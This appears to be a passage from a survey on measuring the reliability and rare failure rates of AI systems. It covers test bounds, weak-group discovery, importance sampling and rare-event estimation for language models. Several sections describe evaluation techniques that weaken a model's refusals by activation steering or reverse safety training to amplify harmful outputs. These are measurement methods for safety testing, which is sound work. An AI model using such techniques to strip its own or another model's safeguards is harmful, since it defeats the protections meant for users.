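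Butler and Finelli then considered two ways to get by with less testing. One is a reliability growth model, which uses the failures that testers have already found and fixed to predict how reliable the program has become. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these values and extended it to the required level, which it reached after 23 fixes. At ten inputs a second, just finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. The model saves no time because testers must observe more failures to use it, and these become extremely rare as bugs are fixed.

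Designers can also use redundancy. Suppose three separately written versions of a program vote on each output, so the system fails only if at least two are wrong together. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate testers can measure, and the versions fail independently, the system fails only about three times in 10¹⁰ hours. But if two versions fail together once in 10⁷ hours, the system fails hundreds of times more often than calculated, and a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. To confirm independence, testers would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which is as hard as measuring the system's own failure rate.

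### Ways around the limit

Testing can still demonstrate more modest levels of reliability. The software that can shut down the Sizewell B reactor was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 requests. Bishop and colleagues recount that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut down the reactor. Regulators accepted that figure based on the development process and analysis of the code. Extensive testing supported it directly, at a high confidence level, only after they had licensed the reactor.

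Testing many copies at once also saves time, with 10,000 copies completing 10⁹ hours of running in about 11 years. Copies of an AI agent are cheap, so a company could run millions of test requests in a day, but it would still need that many different realistic requests and a way to judge the results. To show at 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in a million requests, the company would need three million results with no failures. Checking them by hand at one minute each would take 50,000 hours.

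Systems that rarely act are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that, at a tenth of a second per test, an average of about 16 days of testing could show that a system receiving one input a month meets even their strict target. They considered this of little use for flight control systems, which handle ten or more inputs a second.

Evidence from earlier products can support a stronger prior, but often not a much stronger one. If a development method has produced an acceptable system n times out of n, and assessors start with a uniform prior on its success rate, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the eleventh system falls short is still 8%. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, extended this model to include each earlier product's operating record. They found that even excellent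 records raised confidence in a new product only modestly. Assessors usually have a lot of data on a few products, which tells them little about how much products differ. An AI company may have records of millions of conversations with each of three earlier models, but these are only three examples of how reliable its models turn out to be.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that the basic message of their argument still held after 20 years. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt now concerned the test equipment and the grader rather than the number of tests. They also noted that other authors often misread them as setting a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as 1 in 10,000, when they had argued that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available for it.

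Littlewood and Strigini would now put more emphasis on how confident assessors are in a claim. Some engineers they respected rejected failure probabilities for design faults, saying that estimating them wasted effort and encouraged self-delusion. Others cited the 1993 argument to defend aviation's practice of certifying software without a failure probability. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the two camps could settle which practices give better assurance only by estimating how often the resulting systems fail. They consider it useful to learn that an estimate gives little ground for confidence before deployment.

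### What breaks the bounds for AI systems

A large test of an AI system may contain far less information than its size suggests. Suppose the refund shop's 1,000 test requests are really 100 requests, each in ten wordings. If the agent handles one wording correctly, it will probably handle the others correctly too. Kaur uses a standard correction for this, which divides the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

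where m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 tests are worth about 526 independent ones. If ρ = 1, they are worth only 100, and the bound after a clean test rises from 0.3% to 3%. Kaur adds that putting the reduced number into the exact formula is only an approximation, and that a model of the correlation itself is better.

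ρ cannot be estimated from a test with no failures, because every result is the same. For the same reason, the clustered standard error that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for related questions is zero in such a test. Testers therefore have to take ρ from earlier tests in which some requests failed, or cautiously count each group of similar requests as a single request.

Repeated runs of the same request raise a similar problem, and they make it easy to count the wrong thing. Kaur describes a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response the evaluators judged harmful. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But the evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate how often a user would receive a harmful response.

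The bounds also apply only to the mix of requests in the test. If the shop's testers wrote 10,000 requests in a single currency and the agent handled them all correctly, the bound would be 0.03%. That bound would hold for single-currency requests, but the agent's failure probability in real use is more than three times as high. Kaur proves that, without an assumption connecting the test mix to real use, a test with no failures puts no bound on the failure probability in real use.

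One such assumption is that no kind of request is more than, say, three times as common in real use as in the test. The failure probability in use is then at most three times that in the test, so 1,000 tests without a failure give an upper bound of 0.9% instead of 0.3%. The assumption fails if customers send a kind of request that the test omits.

A model may also have seen the test requests, or their answers, during training, in which case its success on them provides little evidence about new requests. Testers can correct for this only if they know which tests the model has seen. For example, if a model passes 1,000 tests and half of them were in its training data, the testers can discard that half and use the bound for the remaining 500, which is 0.6%.

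The same thing happens on a smaller scale when developers adjust an agent's instructions until it passes a set of requests and then report its results on that set. *READY or Not* avoids this by choosing its threshold for human review on one set of cases, then calculating the bound on another without changing the threshold. The refund shop could similarly test its agent on requests that customers sent after the model's training ended and that the developers had never used.

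## Finding the inputs on which failures concentrate

The refund agent makes all of its wrong payments on the 1% of requests that involve two currencies. If the shop knew this, it could send those 100 requests a day to its clerks and avoid all ten of the day's wrong payments. If the agent were equally likely to err on every request, sending 100 requests a day to the clerks would prevent only one wrong payment every ten days. The failure probability is 1 in 1,000 in both cases, so the shop can't tell from that number alone whether such a simple remedy exists.

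Failures with a common cause are also easier to fix. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) contrasts systematic errors, such as always missing a term that isn't in the system's dictionary, with random ones that have no single cause. One fix can remove many systematic errors at once, but retrying doesn't correct an error that a model makes every time.

Current models make both kinds of error. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, with six attempts at each. The questions come in sets of four close variants, and the strictest score requires a model to answer all four variants correctly four times each. On average, roughly half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and half from questions with mixed results. The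 refund agent's errors would be in the second half, because they depend on the input but the agent still pays nine out of ten two-currency refunds correctly.

Weak spots can be very narrow. When one of the 12 best models failed on any of the four variants in a set, it usually failed on only one. But different models often failed on the same one. In one set, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three variants together had only 11. Such overlap makes a second model less likely to catch the first one's errors.

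### From failed cases to a weak group

Testers can look for a weak group by labelling failed cases and comparing them with successful ones. In the earlier test of 1,000 foreign orders, the refund agent made 20 wrong payments. Suppose the testers label every request with a few features:

| Feature of the request | Among the 20 wrong payments | Among the other 980 requests |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has ordered before | 12 (60%) | 578 (59%) |
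| The request arrived at a weekend | 7 (35%) | 294 (30%) |
| Two currencies are involved | 20 (100%) | 180 (18%) |

Only the number of currencies stands out. Of the 200 requests with two currencies, 20 failed, and none of the other 800 did. Returning customers account for most of the failures, but they account for the same share of the successes, so someone who read only the failed cases might wrongly suspect that being a returning customer makes failure more likely.

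The testers then describe the weak group in terms that someone else could apply to new requests, such as "the customer paid in one currency and wants the refund in another". They check the description on fresh data, for example 200 two-currency requests and 200 similar ones in a single currency. If the description is right, they should see about 20 wrong payments in the first set and none in the second.

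*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma et al., 2026) automates this check for AI agents. For each failure, a model proposes a cause and builds new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the setting, data or output format. The same agent then attempts them. Of the 94 explanations tested on at least three new tasks, 48 were followed by no recurrence of the failure, and only 20 by recurrence on two thirds or more of the tasks. A convincing explanation of a single failure is therefore weak evidence of a general problem.

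A correct explanation can also fail this check if the error is only occasional. In three attempts at each of three new two-currency tasks, the refund agent would have a 39% chance of making no errors and only an 18% chance of making an error on at least two tasks. The testers would need 44 new two-currency requests for a 99% chance of seeing at least one wrong payment.

### The danger of searching many groups

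Testers who don't know what to look for will want to compare many groups of inputs, and some will look bad by chance. If they compare 200 groups at the 5% significance level and none is really worse than the rest, about ten will still seem worse. Reporting the worst of the ten as a discovery would be a mistake.

The simplest protection is to use fresh data to retest the ten groups that passed. If all ten were false discoveries, an average of 0.5 would pass again at the 5% level. Testers can also use a stricter threshold from the start. Dividing 5% by the 200 groups gives 0.025%, which keeps the chance of any false discovery at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the groups by p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the group is no different. It then finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at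 most r/200 of a chosen limit, such as 10%, and accepts the r groups with the smallest p-values. Under suitable conditions, this keeps the average share of false discoveries among the accepted groups at or below the limit.

A few failures can be enough if they are highly concentrated. Suppose each of the 200 groups contains 1% of requests. Testers learn almost nothing from a single failure, because it will belong to two of the groups on average. But if a test produces two failures, the probability that both belong to a particular group by chance is 0.01%, which is below even the strict threshold.

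Smaller differences are much harder to confirm. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, examined the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5 on samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks. An automatic search found groups with error rates of up to 57% on one benchmark and 93% on the other. When the researchers tested a fixed list of features and allowed for chance, they confirmed none of them. In one split, examples with a high density of names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than the others, but only 5 points lower on the held-out half.

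These samples were too small to rule out real weaknesses. The researchers' method compares each feature with randomly shuffled copies of itself. In simulations with the same sample sizes, it confirmed true differences of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time, and differences of 36 to 47 points about 80% of the time. It confirmed the same patterns as the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 10% limit on the false discovery rate, but gave more false alarms in simulations with no real patterns, so testers can use Benjamini–Hochberg instead.

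### Automated searches

"Slice finding" is an automatic search for groups of inputs on which a model does badly. Early methods relied on labels already in the data (*BehaviorBox*, 2025), so they could find only groups that someone had thought to record. For example, if the shop's log lists the currency of each order but not of each refund, searching those labels won't reveal the refund agent's problem.

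When labels are missing, intuition about which questions are hard is a poor guide to where models will fail. Across 19 kinds of question, Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to do worse where people did better. People made the most mistakes on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models struggled to count objects in pictures. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found that 15 models were most reliable on questions of medium complexity rather than the simplest ones.

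Newer methods use language models to create the labels. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to describe the skill each question tests, arranges these skills in a tree from broad to specific, and looks for branches with low accuracy. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on using trigonometry to analyse geometric figures. *EvalTree* doesn't correct its statistical tests for the number of branches, so a user should confirm each weakness on new questions. Still, training on practice questions aimed at these weaknesses improved accuracy on a maths benchmark 2.5 times as much as training on general maths questions did.

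Testers can also search near the failures they already know. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 safety prompts five times each on two small models, then 150 times each in a separate test. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe responses stayed at 7.5%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. The researchers used the first test to predict which apparently safe prompts would fail in the second. The 10% they ranked riskiest contained 25.4% of the prompts that later failed for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma 3n E4B. For Qwen, ranking prompts by similarity to known failures worked almost as well. Some of the later failures may be false alarms, since the grader agreed with a human on only 80% of sampled responses.

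Failures can be spread across many small groups. Huang and colleagues sorted 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and agent program into 565 groups, the largest of which had only 15 members. The number of groups depends heavily on how similar their members must be. On a set of 961 failures, the method produced 505 groups with its usual rule against overly broad groups and 23 without it, including one with 650 failures. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) describes a search for kinds of rewording that make a Qwen model fail. The strongest cluster contained only about 1.08 times as many failures as expected, and the search found no clear rule.

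### Rare errors in school maths

The clearest evidence that failures concentrate on certain inputs comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They turned nine school maths problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, which gave about 100,000 versions of each. Because a formula gives the correct answer to every version, they could grade any number of attempts automatically. They tested three small models, taking the most common of several answers as the model's final answer.

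In some combinations of model and template, a single value accounted for most of the failures:

| Model | Value | Share of failures with this value | Share if failures were even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 1 cup of water in a recipe's ratio | 86% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (low reasoning effort) | 2/7 as the fraction of balls that are blue | 82% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 35 as the area of a fruit field | 81% | 11% |

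The recipe problem is to find the number of teaspoons of sugar, given the ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water and the total number of teaspoons and cups combined. When the ratio contained one cup, Qwen often converted cups into teaspoons, which the problem doesn't require. The gpt-oss model repeatedly calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

Voting over more answers made failures rarer but more concentrated. On the recipe problem, Qwen's failure rate fell from 0.295% with four votes to 0.020% with 16. Kim and colleagues measured concentration as the share of failures that would have to move to other values of a variable for the failures to be spread evenly. For the most uneven variable in this problem, that share rose from 75% to 94%. Voting can correct an occasional error, but not one that the model makes on most attempts.

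The study also found differences that an ordinary benchmark would often miss. On a problem about fish, with 16 votes, gpt-oss failed on 0.025% of versions, Gemini on 0.033% and Qwen on 0.061%. All three were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss. In a test of 1,000 random versions, gpt-oss would have a 78% chance of a perfect score and Qwen a 54% chance, so the test would often not show which is more reliable.

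### Importance sampling

Once testers suspect that a group is weak, they can get a more precise estimate by deliberately testing it more often than it occurs in use and reweighting the results, as for any test with the wrong mix. Statisticians call this importance sampling. With q(x) for the share of requests of kind x in real use and t(x) for their share in the test, the estimate from n tests is:

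failure probability = (1 / n) × the sum of q(x) / t(x) over all failed tests

Suppose the refund agent's testers run 1,000 tests, tossing a coin before each to decide whether to draw from the log's two-currency requests or from all its requests. On average, two-currency requests make up 50.5% of the tests, because they are all of the first half and 1% of the second. The testers count each failure on a two-currency request as the request type's share of the log divided by its share of the tests, which is 0.01 / 0.505, or about 0.0198. They can expect 50.5 failures, which gives an estimate of 50.5 × 0.0198 / 1,000 = 0.001, the true failure probability.

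The variance of this estimate is:

variance = (Σ q(x) · f(x) · q(x) / t(x) − p²) / n

In an ordinary test, q(x) / t(x) is 1 for every request, so the variance is (0.001 − 0.000001) / 1,000 and the standard error is about 0.001, or 100% of the failure probability. In the targeted test, the first term falls to 0.001 × 0.0198, and the standard error falls to about 0.00014, or 14% of the failure probability. The testers would need about 53,000 ordinary requests, 53 times as many, to get the same standard error.

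### When testers pick the wrong group

Importance sampling can also make an estimate worse. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that it can make an intractable problem easy or produce an estimate with infinite variance. If the refund agent's testers wrongly suspect gift orders, which are also 1% of requests but never involve two currencies, the agent will pass every test on those orders. If they test only gift orders, they will always estimate a failure probability of zero.

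The coin toss in the example protects against this because half of the tests still come from ordinary requests. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, explains that including the ordinary mix of requests in the tests limits the weights. If a share λ of the tests comes from ordinary requests, every kind of request is at least λ times as common in the test as in real use, so no failure can count as more than 1/λ failures. The table shows what 1,000 tests of the refund agent are worth for several values of λ.

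| Share of tests from ordinary requests (λ) | Standard error, right group | Equivalent ordinary tests | Standard error, wrong group | Equivalent ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 14% | 53,000 | 141% | 500 |
| 10% | 10% | 99,000 | 316% | 100 |
| 0% | 9% | 111,000 | The estimate is always 0 | None |

Cutting the share of ordinary inputs in a test from 50% to 10% nearly doubles the test's value if the testers are right about where failures concentrate, but cuts it to a fifth if they are wrong. Half is therefore a sensible share when the testers have only a hunch.

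Testers who pick the wrong group may not notice. If half of the tests are on gift orders, they have a 61% chance of seeing no failures, and the usual formula would then give a standard error of zero. In that case, they should use only the ordinary half of the test. By the rule of three, about 500 ordinary requests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate.

### The cross-entropy method

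The cross-entropy method searches for the weak group and adjusts the sampling as it goes. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, describe it as an adaptive form of importance sampling that is particularly useful for rare events. Testers first need a list of features that describe each input, such as the numbers in a maths problem. Kim and colleagues then proceed as follows:

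1. Start with the ordinary frequency of every value of every feature.
2. Draw a batch of inputs at these frequencies, run the model on them and keep the failures.
3. For each feature, calculate how common each value is among the failures, using the importance weights to correct for the current sampling.
4. Move the sampling frequencies part of the way towards these shares. If the batch had no failures, leave them unchanged.
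5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, mix in some ordinary inputs, and estimate the failure probability by importance sampling.

The cross-entropy method is designed to sample inputs in the same proportions as they occur among real failures. It is named for the way it measures the distance from that goal.

Suppose the shop's testers draw 5,000 requests in each round and then move the sampling frequencies a tenth of the way toward the frequencies among the failures, as Kim and colleagues did. The first round should produce about five wrong payments, all on two-currency requests. The share of two-currency requests then rises from 1% to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%, so the second round should produce about 55 wrong payments. After ten rounds, two-currency requests make up about 65% of the sample. The testers don't need to suspect currencies in advance, as long as their list of features includes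 the number of currencies.

If each round had only 500 requests, the first round would have a 61% chance of producing no failures, and the testers would have nothing to learn from. Kim and colleagues left out nine of their 27 combinations of model and template because about 100,000 versions produced no failures. The method therefore helps least when failures are so rare that testers can't find the first few.

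The amount of work the method saved depended on how concentrated the failures were. The table shows how many times more inputs ordinary sampling needed than targeted sampling for an equally precise estimate. A tenth of the targeted sample came from ordinary inputs.

| Model and problem | 4 votes | 8 votes | 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fruit harvest | 1.06 | 2.75 | 156 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, fish | 3.68 | 6.50 | 16.4 |
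| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, popcorn | 1.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The 156-fold saving is exceptional, and no other combination reached even 20-fold. On the popcorn problem, Gemini's failures were common and fairly evenly spread, so no saving was possible. Kim and colleagues expect less benefit without voting, because occasional errors then weaken the pattern. These figures also count each input once, although an input with 16 votes requires 16 answers from the model.

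A tester with a new system may save less than Kim and colleagues reported. They tried many sample sizes and reported the best results among those whose confidence intervals were accurate. They could check this accuracy because they had already run every version of each problem. To save computing time, they stored 16 to 40 answers per input and simulated the votes by drawing from these repeatedly, so their results only approximate those from fresh answers. They didn't test large models.

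The method is hard to use elsewhere mainly because it needs a list of features. A maths template has a few variables with known values, and a formula gives the answer. Customers can describe a refund in endless ways, so estimating very rare failures on such requests requires methods that don't depend on listing the inputs.

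## Estimating failures too rare to see in ordinary tests

Suppose the refund agent reveals another customer's address once in a million requests, a much more serious failure than a wrong payment. A test of 10,000 requests has a 1% chance of showing it. At 10,000 requests a day, it would happen at the shop about once every 100 days. If a supplier sold the same agent to 100 such shops, it would happen about once a day across all of them.

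Published safety tests are often far too small to measure such failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about 0.1%. Measuring a one-in-a-million failure rate directly, with a standard error of about 30% of that rate, would take about ten million runs.

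Researchers have developed three ways to estimate rare failure rates with fewer tests. Splitting breaks the rare event into a sequence of more likely ones. Reweighting makes the failure more common in testing, then corrects the estimate for that change. Extrapolation measures how close each test came to failing and uses the pattern to estimate failures under heavier use. None of these methods requires the list of input features that limits the cross-entropy method.

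### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure can be rare because few inputs trigger it, or because the model seldom gives a bad answer to any one input. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center, addresses the first case by estimating how often a random input makes a small model choose one particular token (a word or part of a word) next. The model always picks the token it rates most likely, so only the input is random. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran models of one to four layers on about 4.3 billion random inputs.

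*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) retested the 2024 methods on targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Some of these methods search for inputs that produce the target, but for the rarest targets they often found none and gave an estimate of zero. Another works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally. It splits each set of activations into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns n runs into n² combinations. This treats the two parts as independent, but they aren't fully independent, and the method overestimated the rarest probabilities.

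Much of the later work fixes the input and studies rare outputs instead. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, a difference that could not be seen from the models' most likely answers alone.

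Grader errors may account for part of these increases. A grader that wrongly flags an average of one in 10,000 harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Suppose the shop wants to know how often its agent gets stuck and writes a reply of more than 20,000 words. Testers can approach that length in stages:

| Level | Reply longer than | Share of the previous level | Share of all replies |
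|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 words | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 500 words | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1,200 words | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 4,000 words | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 20,000 words | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |

The testers don't need to know these lengths in advance:

1. Run 1,000 random requests and keep the 100 with the longest replies. The shortest of these replies sets the first level.
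2. Make small random changes to those 100 requests and run the new versions. If a reply falls below the level, go back to the previous version. Continue until there are 1,000 requests again.
3. Keep the 100 with the longest replies, which sets the next level, and repeat.
4. On reaching 20,000 words, multiply the shares: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001.

This takes 1,000 runs for the first level and 900 for each of the others, or 4,600 in total. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be about 21% of the probability, and ordinary sampling would need about 2.2 million runs to match it. The real error is larger because the changed requests resemble the ones they came from.

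The changes in step 2 must also preserve how common each request is, so testers need a formula for its probability. Nobody has one for customers' messages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using artificial prompts. For each prompt, a small second model converts 200 random numbers into 40 tokens.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort would produce at least 20,000 tokens on about 1 in 3,000 of these prompts, according to an estimate from 3,700 runs. The estimate for GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, from 1,900 runs, was about 1 in 76. In four checks on other models, the average of five estimates agreed with direct counts.

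Eshra and colleagues present these probabilities as a controlled way to compare models. The figures don't predict behaviour in ordinary use. Phi-4-reasoning reached 20,000 tokens on all 200 of its prompts, and using a different second model changed one estimate by a factor of almost 60.

Splitting can also take place within an answer. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted a method from physics. With 100 answers to one request, it could go like this:

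1. Start the answers with a weight of 0.01 each.
2. Pause after a few words and group the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. Suppose 95 look ordinary and 5 look risky.
3. Continue with 50 answers from each group, copying risky ones and dropping ordinary ones. Each group keeps its total weight, so an ordinary answer now weighs 0.95 / 50 = 0.019 and a risky one 0.05 / 50 = 0.001.
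4. Repeat at later pauses, then add up the weights of the answers that fail. If two answers with a weight of 0.001 fail, the estimate is 0.002.

The estimate is right on average however the testers form the groups, but poor groups make individual estimates vary widely. Liu and colleagues tested the method by estimating how likely a very small model, TinyStories-33M, was to write a toxic story. For one story opening, about a million direct samples gave a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. One of the best versions of the method gave an average of 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 repetitions of 14,336 samples each.

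That close agreement means little, because the direct figure rests on only about 13 toxic stories. Single estimates also had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the probability itself. This version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and grouping by toxicity score alone was less efficient than direct sampling. Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples on failures with probabilities of 0.25% to 3.8%, which are common enough to count directly.

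Parulekar and Liu estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ by splitting in activation space, where small changes are easier to make than in text. Their method keeps the most promising 40% of 2,000 sets of activations at each level, so it needs about 23 levels to reach 10⁻⁹. Its weaknesses are that it can reach activations no real text would produce and that it has been tested only on models with one to four layers.

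### Making the failure more common

Reweighting applies importance sampling to outputs. Testers alter the model so that it fails often, then weight each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the original model reveals an address in a particular way once in a million answers and the altered model does so once in ten, each of these failures has a weight of 0.00001. A test of 1,000 answers from the altered model would produce about 100 failures, giving an estimated failure rate of 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million.

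Angell and colleagues steer a model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations to weaken its tendency to refuse. They choose the steering strength with a version of the cross-entropy method. Their estimates matched direct counts with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low to confirm with 10,000 direct samples.

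They also found that an estimate for one wording may not hold for another. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was zero, but the worst of 25 rewordings had a 14% chance of getting a harmful answer.

The main danger is that the altered model may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose the refund agent also attaches another customer's invoice to four answers in a million, and the altered agent does this in only ten in a million. The true failure probability is then five in a million, and the estimate is still correct on average over many tests. But a test of 1,000 altered answers has a 99% chance of showing no invoice failure, so its estimate will usually be about one in a million, five times too low. If an invoice failure does appear, it counts as 0.4 of a failure and makes the estimate about 80 times too high.

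*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a search for changes to a model's weights that make it fail often while preserving the relative frequencies of its different failures. These aims conflict because limiting the changes to preserve those relative frequencies can also keep the failures rare.

### Reversing the effect of safety training

Developers often have two versions of a model, one from before and one from after training that made a failure rarer. Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, uses the difference between them:

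1. For each possible next token, subtract the later version's log-probability from the earlier version's.
2. Add a multiple α of this difference to the earlier version's log-probabilities. At α = −1 this gives the later version, at α = 0 the earlier one, and at higher values a model that usually fails more often than either.
3. Generate a batch of ungraded answers, typically 128, at each of several values of α and measure how far the model has moved from the earlier version. This distance levels off when nearly all answers fail, so choose a value of α before that point.
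4. Grade 1,024 new answers at that value to find the failure rate.
5. Calculate the slope s, the average rate at which the log-probability of each failed answer changes with α.
6. Extend the line back to the real models. At any value β, the estimated failure rate is the rate at α multiplied by e^(s(β − α)).

In one case, the model had to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers (12%) failed. If the slope meant that each step back divided the failure rate by five, the estimated rate for the later version, 5.5 steps back, would be about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵.

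Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on versions of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to write safer code. They compared its estimates with direct counts of failures for 41 combinations of task and model version, with failure probabilities down to a few in 100,000. The estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 of the 41. They included only combinations with at least five failures in the direct count, and the tasks were short.

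ALE also produces a reweighted estimate from the same graded answers. For single expressions, which tended to fail in one way, both estimates were usually close. Whole functions can fail in several ways, and the reweighted estimate was sometimes far off for them. In one case, none of the failing programs in the direct count appeared among the amplified failures, and the reweighted estimate was almost 80 times too low, while the extended line was only 31% too high.

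Extending the line doesn't always give an accurate estimate. In another task, training had taught the model to read files with a safe function. In all the final version's remaining failures, the model used that function but mishandled an error, a kind of failure the training had not targeted. Extending the line gave an estimate about eight times too low, and reweighting gave one about 24 times too low.

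### Projecting from a small test to heavy use

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimate how likely the worst request is to produce a failure when a model receives far more requests than in testing. For every request in a test, they measure p, the chance that the request produces the failure, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. They then extend the line to rarer requests.

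In the following example, the exponent halves with every tenfold increase in requests, which gives a straight line on this scale. The testers try 1,000 requests and use the results to project the last two rows.

| Number of requests | Typical failure probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² (projected) |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ (projected) |

The testers would probably see no failures in 1,000 runs, but they could still warn that the first 100,000 requests are likely to include one that fails about one time in ten.

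Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, but some missed by much more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

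In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful text, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer would have taken too many samples. Angell and colleagues developed their reweighting method partly to make that broader estimate practical. They used its estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but they extrapolated to a group only about 2.3 times as large.

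Like the confidence bounds, extrapolation assumes that test requests come from the same mix as real ones.

### Scoring the estimates

Researchers rank these methods by how far their estimates fall from known probabilities, so they must decide how serious underestimates and overestimates are. Underestimating how often the refund agent reveals addresses may lead its supplier to release an unsafe agent, while overestimating may lead the supplier to pay for unnecessary testing or delay a safe agent.

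Parulekar and Liu propose a scoring rule with an adjustable balance between the two. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the penalty is

q^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − q) / t^α dt

where the integral runs from q to p. Here α is a setting of the scoring rule and has nothing to do with the α in ALE. The table shows the penalties for errors of a factor of ten, with squared error on a logarithmic scale for comparison.

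| Scoring rule | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| Squared logarithmic error | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| α = 2 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| α = 3 | 40.5 | 0.4 |

A supplier that considers a tenfold underestimate about five times as bad as a tenfold overestimate would choose α = 2. An estimate of zero would then get an infinite penalty, so Parulekar and Liu add a tiny constant to t in the denominator to keep the penalty finite.

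The choice of error measure can reverse the ranking of two methods. Parulekar and Liu's splitting method had lower squared logarithmic error than the 2024 activation method at all three model sizes. At α = 2, the older method scored better because its errors tend to be overestimates. That alone is a weak reason to prefer it, since a cautious user could instead multiply the splitting method's estimates by a safety factor.

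### What each method needs and what it can miss

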